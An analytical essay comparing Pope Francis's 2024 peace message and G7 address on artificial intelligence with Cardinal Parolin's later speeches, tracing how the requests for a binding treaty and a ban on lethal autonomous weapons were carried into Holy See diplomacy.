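# Cardinal Pietro Parolin and Pope Francis's 2024 messages on artificial intelligence

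## What Pope Francis asked for in the two texts

Pope Francis led the Catholic Church from 2013 until his death in April 2025. In his last years he twice made requests about artificial intelligence directly to governments. In a message for 1 January 2024, he asked them to adopt a binding international treaty on AI, which would create legal duties for the states that joined it. On 14 June 2024, at a summit of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, he asked them to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, had the job of carrying both requests into diplomacy. The two texts differ more than their shared author and subject would suggest, so their wording is the starting point for seeing what Parolin kept and what he changed.

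### The Holy See and its Secretary of State

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church. The Holy See, not the territory of Vatican City, exchanges ambassadors with states and signs treaties in its own name. In January 2025, the Jesuit magazine America reported that the Holy See had diplomatic relations with 184 countries. It is a permanent observer at the United Nations, so its representatives may speak in the General Assembly but not vote.

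Parolin has been Secretary of State, the Pope's chief minister, since 2013. *Pastor bonus* (Vatican, 1988), John Paul II's law on the Vatican's central offices, placed the Secretariat of State under a cardinal to give the Pope "close assistance" and assigned one of its sections to deal with heads of government. Francis (2022) replaced that law with *Praedicate Evangelium* but kept the Secretariat. Parolin helped to draft the new law, and he explained in Catholic World Report's *How does the new Vatican constitution affect the Secretariat of State?* that a newer section, dating from 2017, looks after the Pope's diplomats.

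A papal text reaches those diplomats through Parolin's office. The Pope needs no approval from a parliament or cabinet, so what he publishes under his own name is the Holy See's position, and its speeches at the United Nations tend to quote popes heavily. Its diplomats can choose which sentences to quote and how to turn a moral appeal into words that a negotiator can use. The Holy See's position does not bind other governments. In a January 2024 speech, Francis told the ambassadors that the Holy See's responsibility among states is "to be a prophetic voice and to appeal to consciences" (Holy See Press Office, 2024).

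### The peace message

Since 1968, popes have published a message each year for the World Day of Peace on 1 January. For 2024 Francis chose the theme "Artificial Intelligence and Peace". He signed the text on 8 December 2023, and the Vatican released it at a news conference on 14 December. In *Message of the Holy Father for the 57th World Day of Peace*, Francis (2023) addressed Catholics first, then the nations, heads of state and government, religious leaders, civil society, and all men and women. The governments matter most, because only they can carry out the request he makes near the end.

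Most of the eight numbered sections describe problems with AI. Francis writes of "forms of intelligence" in the plural because he thinks the systems differ greatly from one another and imitate only parts of what a mind does. He notes that text generators "hallucinate", producing plausible statements without foundation, and he worries about software that might rate mortgage applicants, job candidates, asylum seekers or convicts. He does not think developers' good intentions will solve these problems, and he wants bodies that examine the ethical issues and protect the rights of the people AI affects.

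In section 4 of the message, Francis uses the phrase "technological dictatorship" for what people end up with when they seek absolute freedom and refuse to accept any limit, not for machines seizing power. Such people want to control everything through technology and lose control over themselves. He connects this with what he calls the technocratic paradigm, the habit of judging everything by efficiency, and expects it to leave knowledge and wealth in few hands. Barbara Caputo, a professor of computer engineering in Turin, made the same point more plainly at the news conference. According to USCCB's *AI must serve human potential, not compete against it, pope says* (2023), a report on the United States bishops' website, she said that data, talent, money and computing power were gathering in so few organisations that profit would be their main or only motive.

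In Section 6, on weapons, Francis writes that remote control has already made war colder, because the people who fight it feel less of the devastation and less responsibility for it. He calls research on lethal autonomous weapons "a cause for grave ethical concern". He argues that such weapons can never be morally responsible subjects, because moral judgment is more than an engineer can program into a machine. He therefore concludes that it is imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems".

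That is a request for regulation. Oversight lets states keep using the weapons under supervision, whereas a ban would prohibit them permanently and a moratorium would halt them while states negotiated rules. A strict reading arguably comes close to a ban, because a weapon under truly consistent oversight, with a person deciding on every attack, is no longer autonomous, but Francis does not draw that conclusion. He says that the world does not need new technologies that feed the arms trade, and he worries about terrorists obtaining sophisticated weapons. Still, a government could have endorsed every sentence of section 6 and kept buying autonomous weapons, provided that someone supervised them.

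In one sentence of section 8, Francis urges the nations to agree on "a binding international treaty" covering both the development and the use of AI "in its many forms". The word "binding" rules out a declaration or a voluntary code. Including development extends the request to laboratories, before any product is on sale. The phrase "in its many forms" makes no exception for armies, although Francis does not mention weapons in section 8 or a treaty in section 6. He wants the rules to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and the poor to have a voice in the debate. He gives international organisations a part in reaching and enforcing agreements, but does not name any. He also does not say what the treaty should forbid or by when states should conclude it. Such omissions are normal in a papal message, but they left diplomats with many details to work out.

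### The G7 address

Six months later Francis travelled to Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Apulia in southern Italy, and became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He spoke at a session on AI to which Italy, the host, had also invited other leaders, including those of Argentina, India and Brazil. Because speakers had limited time, Francis began by telling his audience that he would read only the shorter of two versions of his address. USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024) reported that the longer version still went into the official record. The Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) carries that version in English.

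The Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024) prints both versions in Italian. In the short one, Francis kept the core of his passage on machines and decisions and repeated the request for a ban word for word. He dropped a comparison with flint knives, an example about prisoners, and all his remarks on chatbots and generative AI. He also improvised, recommending *Lord of the World*, an English novel of the early 1900s about a future without politics, and adding the words "nor artificial intelligence" to a quotation from his own writings about not stopping human creativity. Some reporters worked from the long version. Tulloch's Vatican News report, *Pope to G7*, recounts the warning about students' essays as if the leaders had heard it. Near the top, the story on the American bishops' website quotes a sentence about making AI a "bulwark"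 against technocratic thinking, which is missing from the transcript.

The address bases its argument on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine can make "a technical choice among several possibilities", using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A person can also decide, which Francis describes as more "strategic" and as requiring a practical evaluation. He is thinking here of people in government, whose decisions affect many others. He calls the ability to decide well *phronesis*, a term from Greek philosophy for practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what is right to do in a particular case. He argues that people must keep the decisions about their own lives and therefore need control over the choices that AI programs make, because human dignity depends on it. He applies this to lethal autonomous weapons, saying that it is urgent to reconsider them and ban their use,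 and that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

In that last sentence, Francis means that nobody ought to let a weapon pick a target, not that it is unable to, since he has already granted that machines choose. His argument also depends on a premise he doesn't state, that killing is always a matter for decision. Few would dispute that premise, but there is disagreement about where the decision takes place. A defender of these weapons could say that a commander who launches one, knowing what kinds of target its program accepts, has made the decision, and that the machine merely carries it out.

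Francis's best answer to this is in a part of the text that he did not read aloud. It concerns software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program estimates how likely the prisoner is to reoffend in the same way, using the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessments, and it may also have access to ethnic origin, education and credit rating. The judge formally decides, but Francis warns that in practice the procedure sometimes leaves "the last word" to a machine, and that an unpaid parking fine from years ago can affect the outcome. The prisoner may have changed since then, and he thinks a machine cannot take into account that human beings "are capable of surprising us by their actions". A fair extension of this to weapons, which Francis does not make himself, would be that the commander decided about a category of targets and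 nobody ever judged the particular person who dies.

The example has a weakness, because a forecast of reoffending is a probability and so allows for surprises, though it cannot identify which prisoner will surprise. Judges often cannot either, and they have their own prejudices. Someone who cares only about results would want to compare the errors of both before condemning the software. That comparison would not settle the matter for Francis, who says later in the address that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes. So evidence that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do would not refute him, but he is also unlikely to convince a general who cares only about reducing civilian deaths. He does not ask for a ban on the prison software. Presumably he treats it differently from the weapons because a court can correct a wrong refusal and nobody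 can correct a death, but he does not say so.

In the Vatican's English version, states should reconsider the weapons "and ultimately ban their use", which can sound like a distant goal. In Italian, the language in which Francis spoke, the ban is the purpose of the reconsidering, and the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) translated the phrase as "in order to ban their use". The Vatican's translators also wrote "proper human control" where the Italian has *significativo*, "meaningful", which is the usual term in arms negotiations. In both languages the first practical step is more human control, so the oversight requested in the peace message is now a stage on the way to something stricter. Francis asks for a ban only on the weapons' use, and asks states to "reconsider" their development. According to the bishops' website, he had "repeated his insistence" on a ban. Holy See diplomats had spoken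 against such weapons for years, but the peace message does not call for a ban.

By contrast, Francis does not repeat his request for a treaty in either the long text or the transcript, and he gave no reason for leaving it out. The footnotes of the long text cite the peace message six times, but never section 6 or section 8, which contains the treaty request. He asks instead for "healthy politics", meaning politicians who look to the long-term common good, draw on many sectors and skills, and prefer fundamental reform to quick fixes. Everyone should use AI well, he says, "but the onus is on politics to create the conditions". A treaty would be one way to do that, as would a national law or a code of practice. Between December and June, his request on weapons became firmer, while his request on AI in general became so broad that no leader present had reason to refuse it.

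### Algor-ethics and the Rome Call

Both texts use the word "algor-ethics", which joins "algorithm" and "ethics". Francis uses it for building ethical values into algorithms from the start of their design. Rome Call (2023), the website of an ethics initiative with Vatican backing, credits the word to Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar with a background in engineering, and traces it to his 2018 book. The website is not an independent source, because Benanti is scientific director of the foundation behind the initiative. But Benanti (2018) did use the word in *Algor-Ethics*, a talk in Rome in May of that year, eighteen months before Francis took it up in a November 2019 speech on protecting children online. In Nexa's *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno "Promoting Digital Child Dignity*, a mailing-list copy of the speech's Italian text, he urges computer engineers to promote "algor-etica" as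 a new field of ethics. An Associated Press profile in America described Benanti as the Vatican's "go-to person" on AI, with the ear of the Pope. Francis very probably got the word from Benanti, though it is hard to prove that nobody used it before 2018.

The meaning of "algor-ethics" has varied. Benanti spoke of a universal language that would make moral values understandable to a machine, which is close to an engineering project. Francis (2020), in *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, described a "bridge" by which the principles of Catholic social teaching, such as justice and the dignity of the person, could enter digital technology through dialogue between disciplines. In the peace message, he uses the term to mean ethics by design, with values guiding a system from the first research to marketing. At the G7, he uses it to mean the "ethical moderation" of algorithms,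 and then a set of principles.

Those principles come from the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Rome Call's *The call* lists six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Accountability means that somebody must always take responsibility for what a machine does. Organisations that endorse the Call promise to apply the principles and to report to the Rome Call on what they have done. Fortune (2020) noted at the launch that Google, Facebook and Amazon were absent, and reasonably expected critics to call the document vague and short on enforcement mechanisms. Later additions to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022) record that sixteen more signatories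 joined at a multi-religious meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024, and the chipmaker Qualcomm in June 2025. In May 2026, according to Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), the Academy's president was still defending the Call, now with support from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical. But the Call creates no legal duties for states, so it cannot replace the treaty that Francis asked for in his peace message.

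At the G7 Francis also presented the Call as a way to find ethical agreement across cultures. He said that cultures rank values differently and that a single hierarchy of values for the whole world seems hard to find, but that people may still find "shared principles with which to address and resolve dilemmas". On this view, people can accept the same principle without settling whose reason for it is right. A Catholic may want somebody to be accountable for a machine's actions because only persons are moral agents, a lawyer because victims need someone to sue, and an engineer because otherwise nobody repairs the fault.

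This method works as long as the principles don't conflict, but sometimes they will. The system that is easiest to explain may be less reliable than an opaque one, and testing a program for bias against a minority may require the personal data that privacy protects. Someone then has to rank the principles, which Francis hoped to avoid. In 2020 he had proposed human rights as a meeting point, which helps a little because courts have long practice in weighing rights against each other. He does not use the method for weapons, where he holds that human dignity comes first for everyone, whatever their scale of values.

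### The claim that generative AI creates nothing new

The long text of the G7 address also contains a factual claim that now looks wrong. Francis says that so-called generative AI is not, strictly speaking, generative. In his account, it searches big data for information and puts it together in the required style, "does not develop new analyses or concepts", and treats a notion as more valid the more often it finds it repeated. He would rather call it "reinforcing". He is thinking of students who let such programs write their papers and so miss the chance to think.

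This was a loose account of the mechanism even in 2024. Developers train a language model to predict text, which adjusts a very large set of numbers inside it, and the model uses those numbers to compose an answer piece by piece. It does not look up passages and rearrange them unless somebody has connected it to a search engine. It often repeats what it met in training, but there was already some evidence from mathematics that it can do more before Francis spoke. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *Nature* on 14 December 2023, the day the Vatican released the peace message. It describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs, a separate program scores what they produce, and the best ones go back to the model to improve. FunSearch worked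 on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can pick in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three of them lie on a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, which it could not have taken from an archive because the largest set mathematicians had known had 496.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, so a defender of Francis could credit them with part of the result, but they did not supply the construction. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later system from the same company, reported a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which had been in textbooks for decades, needs 49. A program that favored ideas according to how often it encountered them would have been unlikely to find the new method.

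Dismissing such results because they only recombine known techniques would mean dismissing most human mathematics too. The worry about students is harder to dismiss. FunSearch uses a scoring program to reject bad answers, but no such check exists for a bland or biased paragraph about the causes of a war. A student who hands one in has done no thinking, even if the software is original elsewhere.

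Francis's case against autonomous weapons does not depend on machines lacking originality. The short version he read at Borgo Egnazia omits the passage on generative AI but keeps the call for a ban. He argues that people must keep the decisions over human life and, in the peace message, that a weapon can never be a morally responsible subject. Both reasons hold however inventive a program is, since a court still could not try it for a killing. But he also writes that the human capacity for moral judgment is "more than a complex collection of algorithms", and readers who have seen one confident statement about the limits of machines fail may trust this one less, which could indirectly weaken his case. A diplomat defending the ban would do better to argue about who should decide than about what machines will never be able to do.

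## Parolin's two 2024 speeches on AI to the Centesimus Annus foundation

In 2024 Parolin gave two speeches on AI to the Centesimus Annus foundation, one in Rome in June, eight days after the G7 summit, and one in New York in September. He draws on Francis in both, but does not repeat the Pope's request for a binding treaty or his request for a ban on autonomous weapons. Two remarks in the June speech could be read as corrections of the Pope.

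### The foundation

John Paul II set up the Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice Foundation in June 1993 and named it after one of his encyclicals, or teaching letters. It is a Vatican body run by lay people. Its United States affiliate, CAPP-USA, dates from 2003. According to CAPP-USA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, John Paul II thought that Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on economic and political life, was not reaching the leaders in business, government and universities who could apply it.

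When Parolin spoke to the foundation, he could stay on one subject, and nobody was going to negotiate over his wording. In June he used that freedom to speak for well over two thousand words. A minister speaking in the UN General Assembly, by contrast, has to fit many conflicts and causes into one speech. The title of Parolin's address there on 28 September 2024 includes peace, sustainable development and human dignity (Parolin, 2024, *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Pietro Parolin*). The freedom of the foundation talks also makes them weaker evidence of policy, because other governments do not treat a talk to Catholic business people as a formal statement by the Holy See.

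### Four kinds of AI

The June conference dealt with generative AI and the technocratic paradigm. The press release, Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice Foundation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Technocratic paradigm* (2024), announced beforehand that the conference would take the papal speech in Apulia into account. The programme, Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice Foundation's *Conferenza Internazionale* (2024), lists Benanti among the speakers on 21 June, along with Roberto Viola, who headed the European Commission's department for digital policy. Parolin spoke the next day in the Apostolic Palace, after the participants' audience with Francis.

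In *Cardinal Parolin Address to CAPP, June 2024*, Parolin (2024) divides AI into four kinds. Predictive AI extends patterns found in past data, for instance in stock trading or medical diagnosis, and becomes unreliable when events break the pattern. Anomaly-based AI learns what is normal and flags departures from it, which helps against cyberattacks that no fixed rule covers. Decision AI sorts information by features a programmer has specified and suggests what to do. Generative AI produces new examples that resemble its training material.

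Parolin takes from the peace message the advice to speak of AI in the plural, and uses the G7 address for the last two kinds. On decision AI, he quotes Francis's distinction between a machine's choice and a human decision, but he also argues that people will have to let machines carry out more decisions themselves because the world produces so much data, by his figure several tens of gigabytes per person per day. He writes of the "inevitability" of this, and admits that it makes it hard to say who is accountable. The argument works for card fraud, because no bank can have a person look at every payment, but it is much weaker for weapons, because a state can always choose to attack fewer targets. Parolin does not apply it to weapons, but he also does not mention the ban that Francis had derived from the same distinction the week before. His only passage on arms concerns remote military action,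 which he fears would make conflicts harder to contain.

Parolin repeats the Pope's claim that generative AI searches data and packages what it finds, so its output is not really "original". In the next paragraph he praises discoveries that scientists could not have made without AI, and gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found with it. Halicin is consistent with the claim, because the program picked the molecule from a library of existing compounds by predicting which ones would kill bacteria. That makes the program predictive AI in Parolin's own scheme, although he mentions halicin in a passage on generative AI. His four kinds of AI are better understood as four uses, since one general-purpose model can now serve for all of them.

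That morning the Pope had sounded more alarmed. In *Audience with participants in the International Conference*, Francis (2024) quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and asked whether anyone wanted that. Parolin recommends a middle course between apocalyptic scenarios and faith in technology as a saviour, using AI to improve people's lives under cultural, social and political control. He takes the loss of control seriously in a different sense, quoting Romano Guardini, a twentieth-century theologian, on modern man: "He has power over things, but not yet over his own power."

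### Jobs, mining and water

Parolin is most concrete about harms that Francis hardly mentioned in his two texts. He expects demand to rise for highly specialised workers and fall for low-skilled ones. He also describes how wages could drop in the jobs that remain. If software guides workers through each task, they need less training, so employers can replace them more easily and pay them less. This could happen even if no machine can do the whole job, which makes it more plausible than many forecasts of mass unemployment. Parolin proposes retraining and support for cooperative enterprises on digital platforms.

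He then says that mining lithium, copper and coltan for electronics threatens wildlife and local communities and often leaves toxic waste in rivers. He adds that data centres need water for cooling, and reports an estimate that training GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT grew, took 700,000 litres of fresh water. That is less than a third of an Olympic swimming pool, so it is weak evidence that training uses too much water. The water needed to run the models for very large numbers of users is a stronger concern, but outsiders depend on the companies to disclose how much they use. Parolin wants tracking of their water use to be mandatory.

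### "At least" a voluntary code

Parolin bases his request for an international agreement on the limits he sees in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by level of risk and bans some uses, such as social scoring. He says that most companies developing generative AI are based outside Europe "and are therefore not subject" to the Act. He concludes that an international agreement with consistent criteria for companies is urgently needed, "at least in the form of a voluntary code of conduct". His premise is mistaken, because Article 2 covers companies anywhere in the world if they put their systems on the EU market. A smaller gap remains, because the Act does little for people in other countries and exempts systems built solely for military use.

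Six months earlier, Francis had asked for a binding treaty, and Parolin could easily be read as asking for less. In this speech he repeatedly cites the peace message for its views on agriculture, dignity and data, but never for the treaty. He describes the message's main objective as a common exercise of reflection and discernment. The minimum he asked for arguably existed already, since the G7 governments had published a voluntary code for AI developers in October 2023.

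By asking for "at least" a code, Parolin leaves room for a treaty. States join treaties, while the code he has in mind is for companies, which can adopt one within months. He is not against compulsion, as his demand on water shows, and he calls legislation necessary, though insufficient without education. The Holy See had not dropped the treaty either. On 1 April, the Holy See Mission's *Statement at the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (2024) quoted the Pope's request for one in full. Francis himself had left the treaty out at the G7, and on the morning of Parolin's speech he asked only for "effective regulation".

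So Parolin probably meant the code as a first step, but he put it poorly. Negotiators who name the least they would accept usually get no more than that, and any company that preferred a voluntary code could now quote the Secretary of State in support of one. He could have avoided this by adding one sentence saying that the treaty remained the aim.

### Intentions and consequences

Near the end of the speech, Parolin comments on Francis's idea of algor-ethics. The "algoretic approach", he says, "sees artificial intelligence as a moral agent" and offers an ethics of intention. It therefore also needs an ethics of consequence, which judges an action by its results.

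The second half of this is sensible. Suppose engineers build a program to select job applicants and want it to be fair. They leave out sex and ethnic origin, but the program learns from past hiring that people from certain districts rarely got the job, and it rejects them. Only checking the results would reveal the problem, since the engineers' intentions were good.

Francis may not have needed the correction. In the peace message, he had already declined to rely on developers' good intentions and had written that a technology that does not improve life for the whole human race is not real progress. That standard judges technology by its consequences, and Parolin quotes it approvingly shortly before his remark on algor-ethics. Parolin seems to be using the Pope's own texts to supplement a narrow version of algor-ethics, closer to Benanti's early project of making moral values understandable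 to a machine.

The phrase "moral agent" is harder to defend. A moral agent can deserve praise or blame, and Francis had written that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects. The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* repeated this. Explaining algor-ethics that same morning, Francis spoke only of values guiding the development of technology, which leaves the agency with the developers. Parolin may have meant that one limit of algor-ethics is that it treats a program as if it could follow moral rules. If so, he agrees with the Pope that machines are not moral agents, but his criticism is unfair to the Pope's account of algor-ethics.

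The ethics of consequence could also undermine the Holy See's position on weapons, since taken alone it would favour an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. But Parolin says "complemented", so he does not propose using it alone.

### The September speech in New York

Parolin gave the second speech at the dinner the foundation holds each year for the Secretary of State when he comes to New York for the General Assembly, according to Grossnickle's *IPED Dinner with the Vatican Secretary of State and President Tetlow*. The printed programme, CAPP-USA's *Pro Pontifice Dinner* (2024), places the 2024 dinner at the Lotos Club on 27 September, the evening before his UN address. The speech is about a third as long as the one in June and much more general.

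Parolin (2024) says in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI has ventured into realms "once thought to be exclusively human, such as creativity and decision-making". Three months earlier he had denied that generative AI was original and had reserved decisions for human beings. He gives no reason for the change, and may not have noticed it. The new wording is more accurate about creativity, but it gives up the contrast between choosing and deciding that the G7 address depends on.

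He also warns that a few powerful corporations are gathering the resources, data and talent for AI, and that this endangers democracy and equality between countries. He wants the benefits to reach every society, but does not say what to do about the corporations. In June Francis had gone a little further, asking for rules and financial conditions "capable of limiting the monopolizing power of a few".

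The second speech has a passage on autonomous weapons, which the June speech did not mention. Parolin says that machines lack the capacity for moral judgment and that technology should never replace human judgment in matters of life and death. Taken strictly, that principle would rule the weapons out, but he reports a weaker request from the Holy See, for "international regulations to prevent their uncontrolled development". A government could comply by controlling the weapons' development and then deploying them. Parolin does not mention a ban, but this does not mean that the Holy See had abandoned it. On 26 August its envoy in Geneva, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, had opened a speech to government experts with the Pope's words on the subject, as the Catholic bishops of England and Wales reported in CBCEW's *Holy See* (2024).

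Parolin dates the Holy See's work on these weapons from 2014, presumably because states held their first expert meeting on them in Geneva that year. The Holy See had already raised them at an arms meeting in November 2013, where Tomasi spoke of their "grave ethical concern" (*Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*, 2013).

### What the Holy See proposed in 2021

Parolin makes a more important slip about an international body for AI. He says that at a 2021 review conference on conventional weapons the Holy See proposed one "dedicated to the ethical oversight of AI in military contexts". He is right about the occasion, which was the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The conference documents listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, include a Holy See paper on turning ethical concerns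 about such weapons into a framework of rules.

The purpose he gives differs from the one the Vatican delegate proposed in 2021. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021), published on the day of the delegate's speech, reports that he proposed an international organisation for AI to help all states join in the "fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". The wording closely follows the article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology. For weapons, the delegate asked separately for human supervision, a legally binding instrument and, until states had negotiated one, a moratorium.

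Later statements mentioned only the organisation's peaceful purpose. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who serves under Parolin as the Holy See's foreign minister, described it in similar terms at the General Assembly in September 2023, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). In its April 2024 statement, the Holy See Mission cited paragraph 24 of the 2021 paper as the source of the proposal and compared the new agency with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison partly supports Parolin's version, because the atomic agency also inspects nuclear sites to detect diversion of material to weapons. But the diplomats mentioned only its work on peaceful uses and presented the AI agency as a companion to the binding treaty.

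Parolin, or whoever drafted the speech, most likely merged two proposals from the same conference. The difference between them would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to support the idea. An agency that shares technology would offer something to poorer countries and require little of armies, while one that oversees military AI would need access to programs that armies keep secret. The states with the most advanced weapons would have the strongest reason to refuse that access.

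### Agreements and open questions

In the next paragraph, Parolin says that Francis called for "multilateral agreements and their enforcement through international organizations". This paraphrases the sentence in the peace message just before the Pope's request for a binding treaty, but Parolin leaves out the request itself. The paraphrase is still firmer than what he said in June, since nobody can enforce a code that companies are free to ignore. But "agreements" is a looser word than "treaty", and a listener who did not know the message would not learn that the Pope had asked for a treaty.

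Parolin ends with a list of unanswered questions, taken without attribution from the seven points Francis had given the foundation in June. They appear in the same order: responsibility for decisions made with AI, incentives and regulation, education, employment, security and privacy, the effects on people's minds and relationships, and energy. Parolin shortens them, and in the sixth he omits the Pope's warning about a tool "controlled by those who own it or operate it", although it would have supported what he had just said about corporations. The first question, about responsibility, is the most important one to answer for his argument about weapons. If a machine cannot be responsible for a death, then some person or state must be, but Parolin does not say whether that is the commander, the manufacturer or the government that bought the weapon.

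## Parolin at the United Nations in September 2024, and the request for a weapons ban

On 28 September 2024, Parolin read Pope Francis's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly. He had left this request out of his dinner speech in New York the day before, and had not mentioned the weapons when he spoke at another UN meeting on 23 September. Both UN speeches were formal statements of the Holy See's position, unlike his talks to the foundation.

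### The Summit of the Future

The earlier meeting was the Summit of the Future, where UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, a non-binding declaration of priorities. One of its annexes, the Global Digital Compact, deals with AI. The text published by the Holy See (2024) is dated 23 September, but a footnote to Parolin's later speech gives the 24th.

Parolin put AI third, after poverty and disarmament. He asked for a "regulatory framework for AI ethics" that would cover a system from design to withdrawal from use and deal with data protection, accountability, bias and the effect on employment. Francis had raised all of this in the peace message. But Parolin did not say that the framework should be international or binding, so a government could say that its own laws already provided one. When he spoke of disarmament, he singled out nuclear weapons. The speech echoes the G7 address only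 in a remark that technology reflects "the orientation towards the future", which is close to a line of the Pope's.

He then entered formal reservations to the Pact, recording how the Holy See interprets terms it dislikes in a text that others have adopted. In one, the Holy See excludes abortion from "sexual and reproductive health", and in the other it ties "gender" to biological sex. Neither concerns AI, but this does not show that the Holy See was satisfied with the Pact on that subject, because reservations are objections to what a text contains, and the Pope's complaint would have been about what was missing. Still, Parolin was addressing the world's governments and had a new UN text on AI to comment on, and he did not tell them that the Pope wanted a treaty.

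### The General Debate

The General Debate is the yearly session in which leaders and ministers address the Assembly. Parolin spoke there about wars from Ukraine to Haiti, poverty, migration, surrogate motherhood and the climate. The passage on AI is only a few paragraphs long, but it draws more on the Pope's words than the speech at the summit did.

It opens with an attributed quotation from the G7 address about an "exciting and fearsome tool". A comparison with the version published by the Holy See Press Office shows that the next paragraph also comes from that address, but Parolin rewords the Pope without naming him.

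| Francis at the G7 | Parolin at the General Assembly |
|---|---|
| Communities with "a certain cultural continuity" have "heated debates and arguments" | Communities with "a shared cultural heritage" show "a divergence of opinion" |
| "an apparent reduction in the significance of the concept of human dignity" | "a reduction in the significance attributed to human dignity" |
| "ensure and safeguard a space for proper human control" | The same words |

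Parolin uses the Pope's words without quotation marks, as a Pope's minister is entitled to do, but he makes some small changes. Francis had called the human person one of the fundamental concepts "of the West". Parolin leaves out "of the West", which was tactful because most of the delegates come from outside it. He also leaves out the Pope's reason for wanting human control, that human dignity depends on it, and adds his own complaint about machines taking the place of people.

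Parolin then quotes the request for a ban in full and attributes it to Pope Francis, including the sentence that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In the next paragraph, speaking for the Holy See, he wants states to negotiate a "binding ethical and regulatory framework" for both civilian and military uses of AI, and he "reiterates the urgent need for a moratorium" on the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

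The framework is the closest Parolin came in 2024 to the treaty proposed in the peace message. "Framework" is vaguer than "treaty", but a binding text negotiated between states is effectively a treaty. He says more explicitly than Francis that the rules should cover armies. His footnotes to this passage cite only the G7 address, which had not asked for a treaty, so a delegate who checked them would not have found the source of the request.

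### How the three requests fit together

A moratorium, a binding framework and a ban make more sense as parts of a sequence than as competing proposals. States would first stop using the weapons, which each can do immediately by its own decision. During the halt, they would negotiate a binding agreement that permanently prohibits some weapons and sets rules for the rest.

Parolin never says that the framework should contain the ban, or that the moratorium should last until the framework is ready, and he introduces the moratorium with "Nevertheless", as if it were a separate matter. He asks for a ban only by quoting Francis, while in the Holy See's own name he asks for a framework and a moratorium. This may have been diplomatic caution, since it leaves the Pope's moral demand intact and gives governments something easier to accept, or it may have been careless drafting.

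Like the Pope's ban, his moratorium covers the use of the weapons but not their development. A government that observed it could therefore keep designing and stockpiling them, and the more it had spent by the time negotiations began, the less willing it would be to give them up. The Holy See's envoy in Geneva had asked for a broader halt a month earlier.

### Who followed whom

Pope Francis's peace message largely repeated policy that the Holy See's diplomats had already set out.

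Archbishop Gallagher addressed the General Assembly on 26 September 2023, more than two months before Francis signed the message. In the Holy See's *Statement at the General Debate of the High-Level Week* (2023), he asked states to begin negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to observe a moratorium until they had finished. He also supported the proposed AI organisation, which the AI passage of Parolin's 2024 address leaves out. He called human oversight of weapon systems imperative. Francis repeated that sentence word for word in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023).

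The message's best-known sentence on weapons is older still. Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024) quotes the Holy See's Geneva ambassador as saying in 2021 that the human capacity for moral judgment is "more than a complex collection of algorithms", and Francis reused the sentence with small changes. Another phrase in the same paragraph, "grave ethical concern", goes back to Archbishop Tomasi in 2013. Most likely Parolin's department supplied the paragraph or shared its files with whoever wrote it. Francis left out the moratorium and the binding instrument on weapons, which Gallagher had asked for most plainly, so the Pope's message was milder on weapons than his diplomats had been that autumn.

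The G7 address had more influence in the other direction, on the Holy See's diplomats. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. Two months later Gallagher still asked only for an instrument "governing" the weapons, a word that fits regulation as well as a ban. Francis asked for a ban in June 2024, and by October the Holy See's delegation in New York was supporting Guterres's ban and his deadline. The timing does not prove that the Pope caused the change, because the diplomats were already moving toward that position. But envoys can cite a pope's words for years, and the Holy See's diplomats began citing these within weeks.

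### The envoys in Geneva and New York

In March 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who speaks for the Holy See in Geneva, addressed a group of government experts discussing these weapons there. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that he quoted warnings from the peace message, the latest papal text he had, and added that machines, "being objects and not subjects", cannot think, decide or answer for what they do. He urged the experts to give priority to discussing both prohibition and regulation.

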